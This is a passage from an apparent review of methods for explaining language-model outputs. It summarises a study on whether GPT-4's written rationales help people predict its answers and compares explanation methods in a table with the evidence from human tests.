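The experiment with GPT-4 by Hong and Roth suggests that rationales help language models much more than they help people. With rationales, strong language models improved their predictions by about 15 points and weaker ones by about 31 points, averaged over three explained models. The 28 people who made the same kind of predictions improved by only 2 points. On the questions that both answered, the language model's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time, and two sets of yes-or-no guesses can match half of the time by chance.

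People's average gain was small, but gains varied with the type of new question. Their accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question added background facts. It rose by no more than 1 point when a language model had written the new question freely, and in one such set it fell by 2 points.

The participants' comments show how a rationale can mislead. Some first predicted correctly by assuming GPT-4 would answer consistently, then changed their minds because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One argued that because the rationale compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Others found that the rationale didn't cover the condition that had changed. Because participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, a user who relies on rationales may be harder to correct than one who has seen no explanation.

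### Better designs and better understanding

Of the methods in the table, only contrastive scores and written rationales helped people predict a language model's output better in an experiment, and both gains were small. The other methods may work as well or better, but the evidence for them consists of preferences, tests of names or experiments without readers. Jacovi and Goldberg's "predict, select, verify" design guarantees something about the highlight, but it has not been shown to help readers either.

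| Method | What the reader learns | What the reader still has to guess | Best evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive scores | Which words favour this output over a named alternative | How words combine and what other changes would do | Ten students predicted GPT-2 about 1.5 points better than with ordinary scores (Yin and Neubig) |
| Pair scores | Whether two words have a joint effect | Combinations of three or more words | No clear evidence; the tests described here used student models |
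| Chosen phrases | How much each meaningful phrase matters | Whether the model connected the phrases | Four experts preferred them in 64% of comparisons (Boyle and colleagues) |
| Counterfactual examples | The output for one changed text | The output for every other change | No clear gain on film reviews (Hase and Bansal) |
| ConceptX | Which content words affect the meaning of a reply | The role of words such as "not" | No test of readers' predictions (Amara and colleagues) |
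| Steerling-8B | How much each named concept adds to an output | Why a concept is active and what the unnamed ones mean | People judged that the names fit typical words for the concepts (Madsen and colleagues) |
| Written rationales | The reasons the model gives | Whether those reasons drove the answer | 28 people predicted GPT-4 2 points better and became much more confident (Hong and Roth) |
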